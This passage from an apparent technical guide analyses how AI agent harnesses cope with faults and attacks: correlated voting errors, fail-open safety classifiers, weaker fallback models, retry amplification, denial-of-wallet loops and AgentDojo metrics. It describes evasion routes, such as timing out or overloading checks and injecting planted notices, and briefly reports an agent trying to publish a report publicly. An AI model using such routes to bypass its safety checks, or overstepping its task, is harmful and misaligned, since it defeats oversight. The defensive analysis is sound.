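Privacy law may require a company to erase a customer's details, but deleting an entry would break the chain. Kodathala's solution is to encrypt each entry's contents and later clear them while leaving the entry in place. For the chain to remain valid, it must cover something that survives the erasure, such as a hash of the encrypted contents. A hash of the original text would be a poor choice because anyone who had it could quickly recover a short value, such as a four-digit door code, by trying all 10,000 possibilities. Erasure also destroys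 evidence, so nobody whose own actions are in the log should be able to order it.

The ledger must be kept for as long as any request could still take effect or any task is still waiting for approval, which usually means days or weeks. Investigators may need it for much longer, because a false note in an agent's memory can lie unused for months. Keeping everything that long would build up a large store of private data, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the keys, states and hashes for years and the full contents for a shorter period.

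Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will set a legal minimum for high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I. The article doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim, such as that a person approved every payment. A company that makes this claim has to decide in advance which records would show whether it is true, and at least one of them should come from a system the agent can't write to.

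## Redundant agents and majority votes

A bank statement is a good check on an agent's ledger because a single fault is unlikely to corrupt both. Redundant agents, meaning several agents that do the same job, also need to be unlikely to fail from the same fault. Suppose three agents each judge whether an invoice matches a purchase order, and the harness follows the majority. The vote corrects a mistake that one agent makes alone, but not a mistake that two share.

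### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each agent is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, and the remaining agent must be right, so the first case has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The second has probability $p^3$. Together they give

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

At $p$ = 10%, this is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, or 2.8%, so voting removes nearly three-quarters of the errors.

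Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from one shared cause, such as an invoice layout that their common model misreads. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, where one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time and makes all three agents wrong. In the other 95% of cases, each agent is wrong independently with probability $q$. Its total error rate is still 10%, so

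$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, \qquad q \approx 0.0526.$$

The vote fails whenever the shared cause occurs, and otherwise when at least two agents happen to be wrong:

$$0.05 + 0.95(3q^2 - 2q^3) \approx 0.05 + 0.0076 = 0.0576.$$

The failure rate is therefore about 5.8%, twice the rate for independent agents. Adding two more agents lowers it only to 5.1%, and adding even more cannot bring it below 5%.

The software that counts the votes can fail too, for instance by misreading an answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this voter in the calculation. If it fails with probability $v$, and at least two agents fail with probability $\Phi$, the system fails with probability

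$$v + (1-v)\Phi.$$

Extra agents can reduce $\Phi$ but not the voter's own failure rate, $v$, so the system fails at least as often as the voter does. If $v$ is 5% and $\Phi$ is the 5.8% above, the system fails 10.5% of the time, slightly more often than one agent alone.

### Three models and nine chemicals

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a vote in a pipeline that looks up chemical hazards. An agent reads images of a page from the European Chemicals Agency and returns the hazard statements listed for a substance. The researchers gave three models the pages for nine substances, ten times each, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right statements.

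| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The last column assumes that 80% of requests concern substances with several statements. Its ranges come from varying the starting assumptions and don't include sampling error.

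The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it didn't beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. When the members differ this much, the main risk is that the two weaker models, here Gemini and Qwen, outvote the strongest. If their errors were independent, these two would have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence about whether their errors are independent, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three others.

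The only failed vote began when a server error kept Gemini's answer from arriving. The vote then required the other two models to agree, but Qwen left out a statement. An attacker who could make one model time out might cause the same failure deliberately, so teams should test the vote with missing answers.

Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated how much a less reliable voter would raise the failure rate. Using only the individual models' results and assuming a voter that fails once in a thousand requests, they estimated a failure rate of 3.6–6.2%. With a voter that fails 5% of the time, the estimate rose to 8.3–10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone. Nine hand-picked substances are too few to rank these models, and the models may have memorized some of the classifications in training. But a team can repeat the calculation with its own test results.

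### When someone chooses the input

The 5% in the earlier example holds only for ordinary invoices, because an attacker can choose a layout that triggers the shared cause almost every time. If all three agents run the same model with the same prompt, the attacker needs little more effort to fool three than to fool one.

Majority voting doesn't help against a strong enough attack, even when the agents' errors are independent. If an input fools each of three agents with probability $p = 80\%$, the formula $3p^2 - 2p^3$ gives a failure rate of about 90%. Voting reduces errors only when $p$ is below 50%, and an attacker looks for inputs that push $p$ above that.

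Some distributed systems tolerate a fixed number of hostile members, for example two out of seven. In *SoK*, a review of marketplaces where agents buy and sell services, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that honest agents can make correlated errors because they share models, sources, prompts or tools. If one poisoned document misleads three of the seven agents, the system has exceeded its limit even though no attacker controls any of them.

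### Agents that must agree and agents that can act alone

A developer can also add agents as alternatives, any one of which may act. This keeps the service running when an agent crashes, but it gives an attacker more agents to try. Suppose each agent refuses 10% of genuine invoices and approves 2% of fraudulent ones, independently of the others:

| Rule for paying | Genuine invoices refused | Fraudulent invoices paid |
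|---|---|---|
| Any one agent approves | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two approve | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three approve | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Under the first rule, the extra agents improve reliability but nearly triple the share of fraudulent invoices that get paid. If the three agents share every weakness, the system pays 2% of fraudulent invoices under all three rules, the same as with a single agent.

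Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the same problem with servers. Several servers protect a service well if an attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but they add little protection if they all have the same back door. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, each added server gives the attacker another way in.

Some alternatives may also be less secure than others. Google warns that attackers can push a system towards its less secure option, for example by overloading the main agent so that requests go to a backup with weaker checks. A sensible design lets any available agent search the mailbox but requires two to approve a payment, with the policy gate counting the approvals.

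### Choosing parts with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make redundant parts less likely to fail together. *Separation* isolates them from shared causes, for instance by putting them on different power supplies. *Forced diversity* makes them respond differently to influences they can't avoid sharing, for instance by requiring two teams to use different algorithms. *Tailored diversity* combines parts whose known weaknesses are different. Separation can at best make failures independent, but tailored diversity can make joint failures even less likely than independence would.

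They show why with two attack detectors, A and B. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that A misses attack $x$, and $Q_A$ its average over all attacks, and define $\theta_B$ and $Q_B$ in the same way. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the same attacks are hard for both detectors, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all fraudulent invoices have a false account number and half have invented charges:

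| Share missed | False account number | Invented charges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Detector B | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| A and B together | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Two detectors like A | 0.04% | 14.4% | 7.2% |

The complementary pair does much better than the 4% that multiplying the two averages would predict for either pair, and the similar pair does much worse. The gap is wider still against an attacker who knows the detectors and sends the similar pair only invented charges, which succeed 14.4% of the time. The table assumes that misses are independent within each type of fraud, which a team would have to test.

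Littlewood and Strigini therefore want results for each type of attack instead of one average. They also report that programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although using several versions still improved reliability on average. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment on this and makes the same argument about agents, so a designer should measure their diversity instead of inferring it from the providers' names.

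### How often different models share a mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. To express how much independent information the panel provides, Kohli used the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

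The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one set of questions and less accurate on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

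Unequal quality explains part of this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested every group of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen instead combined different models of similar accuracy, the group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. Adding a different model is therefore better than repeating the same one, provided that the two are about equally accurate.

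Chen also measured how often all the models fail on the same question, since a vote can't choose a correct answer that no model gave. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though an error in the answer key would produce the same result. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options, they all failed on 10 of 79. A team that tests its vote on multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how well it will work on open-ended tasks.

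Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Accuracy still matters, though. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two agents each have an error rate of $p$ = 20% and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ = 0.36, the probability that both err is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.10. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method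 of reading the models' internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the invoice is dated before the order" and "the invoice is dated on or after the order". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't detect two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't prove the models are independent.

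### What has to differ

Using different models doesn't help if they all rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes groups of agents that fail together because they read the same corrupted search index, monitoring data or tool output. For example, if an invoice contains a false account number, three models can all copy it correctly and agree on the wrong account.

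The kind of diversity should match the cause of the error. A second model may help when the first misreads a layout. A second data source, such as a supplier register that accounts staff maintain, helps when the invoice itself is false. If a plug-in might alter the results it returns, the second agent needs to get the data through a different tool.

A check that uses a different method gives the strongest protection against planted instructions. Ordinary code that compares the account number with the register can't follow instructions planted in the invoice. It will still approve a false number if an attacker has changed the register, so the agents shouldn't have permission to edit the register.

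### How errors spread between agents

In many systems, the agents divide up the work and pass results to each other instead of voting. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counting how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In chains, the notice moved from one agent to the next. In hub networks, where a coordinator directs several workers, it spread suddenly once the coordinator had adopted it. In peer networks, where agents share messages widely, it reached almost every agent within three steps. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer agent.

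Repetition helps explain why the error spreads rapidly among peers. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their peer networks, each message containing the error has a 37% chance of convincing its recipient, so an agent that receives it from four peers adopts it with probability $1-0.63^4$, or 84%. The spread also depends on where the error starts. In the two hub frameworks, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other.

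In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) also found that the coordinator was the weak point of a hub, but their peer networks resisted errors well. They had five copies of a model make judgements such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and replaced some answers with biased ones. Decisions changed most in chains, especially when the biased answer came near the end. In peer networks with a final vote, replacing up to three of the five answers had little effect.

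The two studies' results probably differ because the agents differed in what they could check. In Chataigner and colleagues' peer networks, every agent had all the facts about the person and answered before seeing the others' answers. Xie and colleagues' agents had little reason to doubt a plausible notice about a data source. A peer network is therefore more likely to correct errors if each agent has its own evidence and commits to an answer before the discussion starts.

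Removing connections between agents can slow the spread of errors but may also lose useful information. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates how many other agents pick up an unsupported claim from each agent that makes it. The figure was 0.86 in a ring, so claims tended to die out, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents, so they tended to spread. But *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that with GPT-4.1 mini, two networks that forwarded information through intermediate agents preserved only 50% and 78% of it, while direct connections preserved nearly all. A long chain that might stop a false account number from spreading might therefore also lose a warning that the number is false.

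Planted instructions can spread along the same connections. One did so in a summary of job applicants that CaMeL agents passed on. Xie and colleagues reduced the spread of false claims by placing a filter between agents. It splits each message into claims, sends back any that contradict confirmed facts, and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence. The filter kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

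### One agent with an independent check

A single agent with a good check can do better than a vote. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the check catches 90% of its errors, an error gets through 1% of the time. The three-agent vote with a shared cause is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the check needs to catch only 42% of the single agent's errors to match that. This comparison leaves out false alarms, and someone still has to deal with the invoices that the check stops.

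The checker must not share the agent's weaknesses, and the same applies to a classifier that approves an agent's actions. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, estimate a checker's effective detection rate by multiplying its normal rate by one minus its dependence on the agent. With a dependence of 0.5, a checker that normally catches 90% of errors catches only 45%. That leaves an error rate of 5.5%, about the same as the vote.

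Several agents become more useful when a task is too long for one. Anchan and Sen model a trade-off in which a single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows, while passing work to a fresh agent loses some information. They measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that splitting the work into five-step pieces would do better than a single agent after about 10 transactions. Splitting did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they tested only one model and no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions.

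In one study, repeated sampling from one agent beat six automatically designed multi-agent systems on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a lot of text, however, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

Extra layers of coordination need especially reliable messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models a hierarchy in which each coordinator takes a majority vote of the agents below it. If each coordinator receives three independent yes-or-no reports from agents that are slightly better than chance, answers improve at each level only when fewer than one in six reports arrives reversed. Correlated errors make this requirement stricter.

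For a single invoice, the office assistant would therefore probably do better with one agent and a register lookup than with three agents reading the same page. Reconciling a year of payments is a better reason to add agents, as long as each can check the original bank records as well as the previous agent's summary.

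## Failing open, failing closed and limits on resources

The supplier register that checks the office assistant's invoices can go down, and so can a policy gate or a safety classifier. The harness can then fail open and let tool calls through unchecked, fail closed and refuse them, or fall back to read-only work. Google gives the example of an access list that won't load, which a system built for availability treats as "allow all" and one built for security treats as "deny all".

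| Response to the outage | In an accident | If an attacker caused the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Let calls through | A few mistakes go unchecked | The attacker's payment goes unchecked |
| Stop everything | All work waits | The attacker has shut the agent down |
| Read only | Payments wait, but searches and summaries continue | Payments stop, and a web request can still leak data |

An attacker has a reason to cause an outage whether the system fails open or fails closed. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a shopping agent's safety check time out. Allowing actions by default let a payment through without review, and blocking them by default stopped 34 of 55 actions.

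Real products differ in whether they fail open or closed. As of November 2025, Microsoft's content filter for its Azure models failed open. If the filter was down or too slow, the request completed unfiltered, and the only sign was an error field in the response. The Coder Cafe, a Google engineer's blog, describes a service for approving machine reboots that fails closed, rejecting them when it can't reach a critical dependency.

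Failing open can be hard to spot in code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. It reports that 30 of the systems had code that accepted a failed or invalid reply as a normal result.

An optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses a model to decide whether a tool call is allowed. Five of the check's six possible outcomes allow the call, including an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but the check turns errors into ordinary approvals. STORM, a research-writing system, rejects a topic if its check crashes but approves it if the model answers "no" without a capital letter. A reviewer should therefore test a crash, a timeout, an empty reply and an unreadable reply separately.

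### Choosing by severity and reversibility

Let $q$ be the probability that a waiting action is harmful, $L$ the loss if it runs (after any undoing), and $D$ the cost of delaying it if it is harmless. If the check would have caught the harm, failing open has the lower expected cost when

$$qL < (1-q)D.$$

Whether failing open is cheaper than failing closed depends on whether an attacker caused the outage. Suppose a day's delay to a €5,000 payment costs €2, and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. In an accidental outage, failing open costs €0.50 per payment on average and failing closed costs about €2. But an attacker who causes an outage does so to get a particular invoice paid. For that invoice, the probability of fraud, $q$, is close to 1, so the expected loss from failing open is close to €5,000.

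If an outsider might be able to cause the outage and influence the action, the harness should therefore ignore the usual value of $q$ and fail open only when $L$ is small enough to accept. $L$ depends on severity and reversibility. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions combines the two. It runs from 0 for a fully reversible action in the local workspace to 10 for irreversible, company-wide harm.

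| Action | While the check is down |
|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo, such as saving a draft | Run it, up to a fixed number, and review it later |
| Minor but hard to undo, such as emailing a regular supplier | Queue it |
| Severe but reversible, such as archiving a shared folder | Hold it for a person who can see its effects |
| Severe and irreversible, such as paying a new account | Refuse it |
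| Harmful to delay, such as blocking a stolen payment card | Allow it under a fixed rule approved in advance |

The last row covers cases where $D$ is large, so failing closed could itself do damage. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its gate fails but still allows a few pre-authorised emergency ones, such as stopping or moving to a marked safe position. These are good choices because they do little harm even if an attacker triggers them. The paper also warns against letting the robot carry out the model's raw request when the gate crashes.

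When an automated check fails, asking a person to decide can be closer to failing open than to failing closed. According to *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a personal blog's reading of the software, if auto mode's classifier hits an error or times out, Claude Code blocks the action and passes the decision to the user. In Anthropic's test, people blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, so an attacker who disabled the classifier might face a much weaker check. Fixed rules should still work when the classifier fails, because Claude Code applies them first, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

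### Degrading in a planned order

*Graceful degradation* means switching off less important functions so that the rest keep working. When resources are short, the office assistant could switch off web research first, then background summaries, and keep the mailbox search, the policy gate and the stop button running longest.

The developer should decide this order in advance, because an agent may otherwise improvise. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

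A system can sometimes fall back on a plan that worked before. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for mobile networks, the controller keeps running its last validated plan if the language model times out. That suits a continuous process, but the office assistant can't repeat yesterday's payment in place of the one due today.

*Load shedding* means refusing some requests so that an overloaded service can complete the others. *Throttling* delays responses instead, which slows down the callers. Google recommends giving security-critical functions high priority, so a harness shouldn't skip gate checks to save capacity. It should also refuse new tasks before it interrupts half-finished ones. Google prefers that servers detect their own overload, because an attacker might fake an outside signal and shut down every server.

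A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a failing service. For example, after five failures in a row, it might block calls for a minute, then let one through as a trial and resume if it succeeds. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, recommends circuit breakers for agents partly because they avoid wasting money on calls to a model provider that is having problems.

The word "open" is confusing here because an open circuit breaker blocks calls to a service, while a harness that fails open lets actions through. If the service is a safety classifier, an open breaker only stops the harness from calling it, and the harness still needs a rule for what to do with each action.

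A breaker shared by all users also gives an attacker a way to disable the classifier. If one malicious document makes the classifier time out, five copies of it could trip the breaker for everybody. The harness should first count failures separately for each task and each source of data.

### Falling back to a weaker model

If the main model is unavailable, the harness can switch to another one. The substitute may complete most of the same tasks but be much easier to attack. When permission checks were off in the prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the three Claude models on average.

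An attack success rate averaged over all traffic hides the risk from a weaker fallback model. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against the main model and 20% of the time against its fallback, which handles 1% of requests. The overall rate is about 0.3%. But an attacker who can overload the main model, or use up its quota, can send every attack to the fallback and succeed 20% of the time.

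A team should therefore test the fallback's security with the same harness and tools, and limit it to read-only work on internal data until it passes. The same applies to a substitute for the classifier. Even a stronger model can be a poor replacement. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, blocked far more authorised actions than Claude Code's original checker.

Some designs have no fallback. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on a simulated chemical plant. After a timeout, the system logs the failure and ends the agent's loop without retrying or switching to a second model. This avoids running an untested model, but the system needs ordinary controls that can keep the plant stable without the agent.

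### How three attempts become 27

Suppose the office assistant looks up a payment while the bank's service is down. The bank's software library tries each request up to three times, the harness runs a failed tool call up to three times, and the model requests the lookup up to three times. One question can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the bank. If a hundred agents do this at once, the bank receives 2,700 calls instead of 100.

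If each call fails independently with probability $f$, the average number of calls is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{26} = \frac{1-f^{27}}{1-f}.$$

If retries allow up to 27 attempts per request, the service receives an average of 1.1 calls per request when 10% of calls fail, 2 when half fail, 9.4 when 90% fail and 27 when all fail. A test with a 10% error rate would therefore show only about 11% extra load. The big increase comes during a serious outage, when the service can least handle it, and it can stop the service from recovering.

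The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry, with waits that grow longer and vary at random so that agents don't all retry at the same time. The harness can also limit retries across all its agents to, say, a tenth of normal traffic, which keeps the total load at or below 1.1 times the normal level. For payments and other side effects, each retry also needs the original idempotency key.

### Accidental loops and deliberate costs

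An agent can also waste resources even when every call succeeds. A search tool with a broken "next page" link might return the same results forever. Someone who controls a tool can cause a similar loop on purpose by returning results that keep giving the agent a reason to continue. An attack that aims to run up the victim's bill is called *denial of wallet*.

Model providers bill by the *token*, a word or part of a word. In an ordinary loop, the model processes the earlier tool results again on every call. If the text starts with $P$ tokens and each result adds $T$, then $N$ calls process a total of

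$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}T$$

input tokens. With $P$ = 2,000 and $T$ = 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and forty calls process 860,000. Four times as many calls cost about 13 times as much, whether the task is honest or not.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured such attacks on several models. Of 69 attacked sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine honest sessions cost $0.025, but those sessions had a different task. Among sessions of exactly four turns, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%. Most of the extra cost therefore seems to come from keeping the agent running for more turns.

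The user may not notice an attack that drives up an agent's resource use. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times with attacks designed to leave the final answer correct. *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that evaluations rarely separate resource use from task completion, so these runs would pass a test that checks only the answer.

Shortening old tool results reduces the cost of both loops and attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full results cost 21–36% more than deleting or summarising them. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 or 11, depending on the provider, while agents whose old results were deleted completed two. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so summarising added no model call that an attacker could exploit.

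The harness can stop a loop without determining whether it is deliberate. It can check for repeated calls, repeated errors and a lack of progress. It should measure progress from trusted records, such as the number of invoices marked as paid in the accounts, because a malicious tool can falsely report progress on every call.

### Budgets and honest long tasks

A budget sets a limit that applies even when the harness fails to recognise a loop. Each kind of budget leaves a gap:

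| Budget | Limits | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Endless loops | One step that returns an enormous file |
| Time | Tools that hang | Many calls running in parallel |
| Money | Large model bills | A cheap action that does great harm |
| Side effects | Repeated payments or deletions | Loops that only read |

PocketOS lost its database to a single call, which no ordinary limit on steps or spending would have prevented.

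Low limits also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive tool-calling turns on 60 runs of legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted every run. A rule based also on how fast the text was growing interrupted none, though the researchers had designed it using the same workflows.

In another test, a fixed budget of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten milestones. The user paid for most of the work and got an unfinished task. A budget that could rise to $0.16 after verified progress let agents complete 22 tasks instead of 13. The increase doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the agents also had more money to spend.

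A team can base limits on what successful tasks cost, with separate limits for different kinds of work. The harness has to enforce these limits before each call, because if it checked usage only afterwards, the last call could exceed the budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes reserving the maximum number of tokens a model call could use, then returning the unused part after the call.

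Their design gives each part of a task a single token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying, restarting or changing its name. On honest tasks, success rates were about the same as without budgets. When an attack returned one very large tool result, the design cut token use by 77%, while the success rate fell by three percentage points. Under the heaviest attack that repeatedly added unnecessary text, it cut token use by only 23%, and the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. Budgets can limit how many tokens an attack uses, but the attack may still prevent the agent from finishing its task.

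Google's *change budget* limits how much automation can alter without supervision. When the budget runs out, it doesn't refill automatically, and a person has to raise it or decide what else to do. For the office assistant, the limit could be €2,000 of payments a day across all sessions, so that an attacker can't get a new allowance by starting another task. But a shared limit lets one sender use up everyone's allowance with junk invoices, so each sender also needs a smaller limit of their own.

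### Stopping halfway

Suppose the office assistant is moving 40 suppliers to a new payment system. It pauses all payments, updates the suppliers' records one by one, and then turns payments back on. If its budget runs out after the 25th record, 15 records are still not updated and the company can't pay anyone. Stopping there prevents further spending but leaves the company worse off than before the task started.

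The harness can reduce this risk by estimating how much of the budget the task will use before it pauses anything, and by working in batches that are safe to leave unfinished. For example, it could pause, update and reactivate five suppliers at a time. It should also set aside part of the budget for finishing or reversing the current batch.

Chen and colleagues keep a separate allowance for recovery, which all the interrupted parts of a task share. It never refills, so an attacker can't obtain more resources by causing interruptions. Before continuing, the system reconciles its earlier actions with trusted records. Across three kinds of attack, recovery raised the success rate from 21–31% to 55–64%.

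If the harness detects a possible attack, ordinary code should handle the cleanup instead of the same agent, whose context may still contain the planted instructions. The code should cancel queued actions, withdraw temporary permissions and restore any settings that are safe to restore. It should then give a person a list of the finished, unfinished and uncertain steps, taken from the action ledger instead of the agent's own account.

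## Testing a design under faults and attacks

A reviewer needs test results to know whether an agent's policy gate, ledger and budget work during an outage or an attack, because a design document shows only that the agent has them. A test result applies only within an *operating envelope*, the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which a claim about the system is meant to hold. Pan and colleagues also require a definition of failure, which should cover both wrong results and unacceptable steps, such as an unauthorised action.

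### Measuring reliability apart from average success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files, and the 26 tasks taken from τ-bench simulate airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, changed data formats and injected faults.

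**Outcome consistency** measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it runs a task. If a share $r$ of the runs on a task succeed, that task scores $(2r-1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is its average score over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

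**Fault robustness** is the success rate with faults divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right).$$

An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% with faults scores 0.9. **Prompt robustness** is the same ratio for reworded requests.

**Calibration** compares an agent's confidence with its results. The agent rates its confidence after each task, and the tester sorts the $N$ results into groups by confidence. For group $b$, with $n_b$ results, average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$,

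$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b - \bar c_b|.$$

An agent that always reports 90% confidence but succeeds 55% of the time scores 0.65.

**Safety** is one minus the violation rate times the average severity of a violation, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because good scores on other measures could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can also hide one, because an agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent with a severe one in 1% both score 0.99. A team should therefore also count violations at each level of severity.

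Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request still made many models perform worse. Recent models were better calibrated and had fewer violations, the most common being a wrong charge or refund.

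Injected faults made little difference to most models, but this result is weaker than it looks. The test injected a fault into 20% of calls, then software around the tool retried each one up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that reached the agent as failures was therefore only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2%. In the published pseudocode, a call that finally fails has also never run. The test therefore leaves out the fault behind the print shop's double payment, where the action succeeds and the confirmation gets lost.

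The study also leaves out attacks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a low average failure probability doesn't by itself establish safety or security.

### One success in eight, or eight in eight

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, independently each time. A programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works needs only one success in eight runs, and the chance of that is $1-0.1^8$, or almost 100%. But an accounts department with eight invoices to pay needs all eight runs to succeed, and the chance of that is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

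The 43% figure assumes that the runs succeed or fail independently. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average success rate is still 90%, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of the tasks. This agent is easier to manage because the team can identify the kind of task it fails and give it to a person.

Under attack, an agent must resist every attempt, so a security result should state how many attempts the attacker had and the share of cases in which the agent resisted all of them.

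### AgentDojo's three measures

Much of the evidence on prompt injection defences comes from a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced. It simulates office work, a workplace chat, travel booking and banking, and combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 security cases. It has three measures:

- **Task success without attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
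- **Task success under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An attack can fail by the third measure and still do damage. If a planted email makes the agent abandon an invoice halfway, the attacker gets no money, but the print shop isn't paid either. Most of the models tested in 2024 had task completion rates 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

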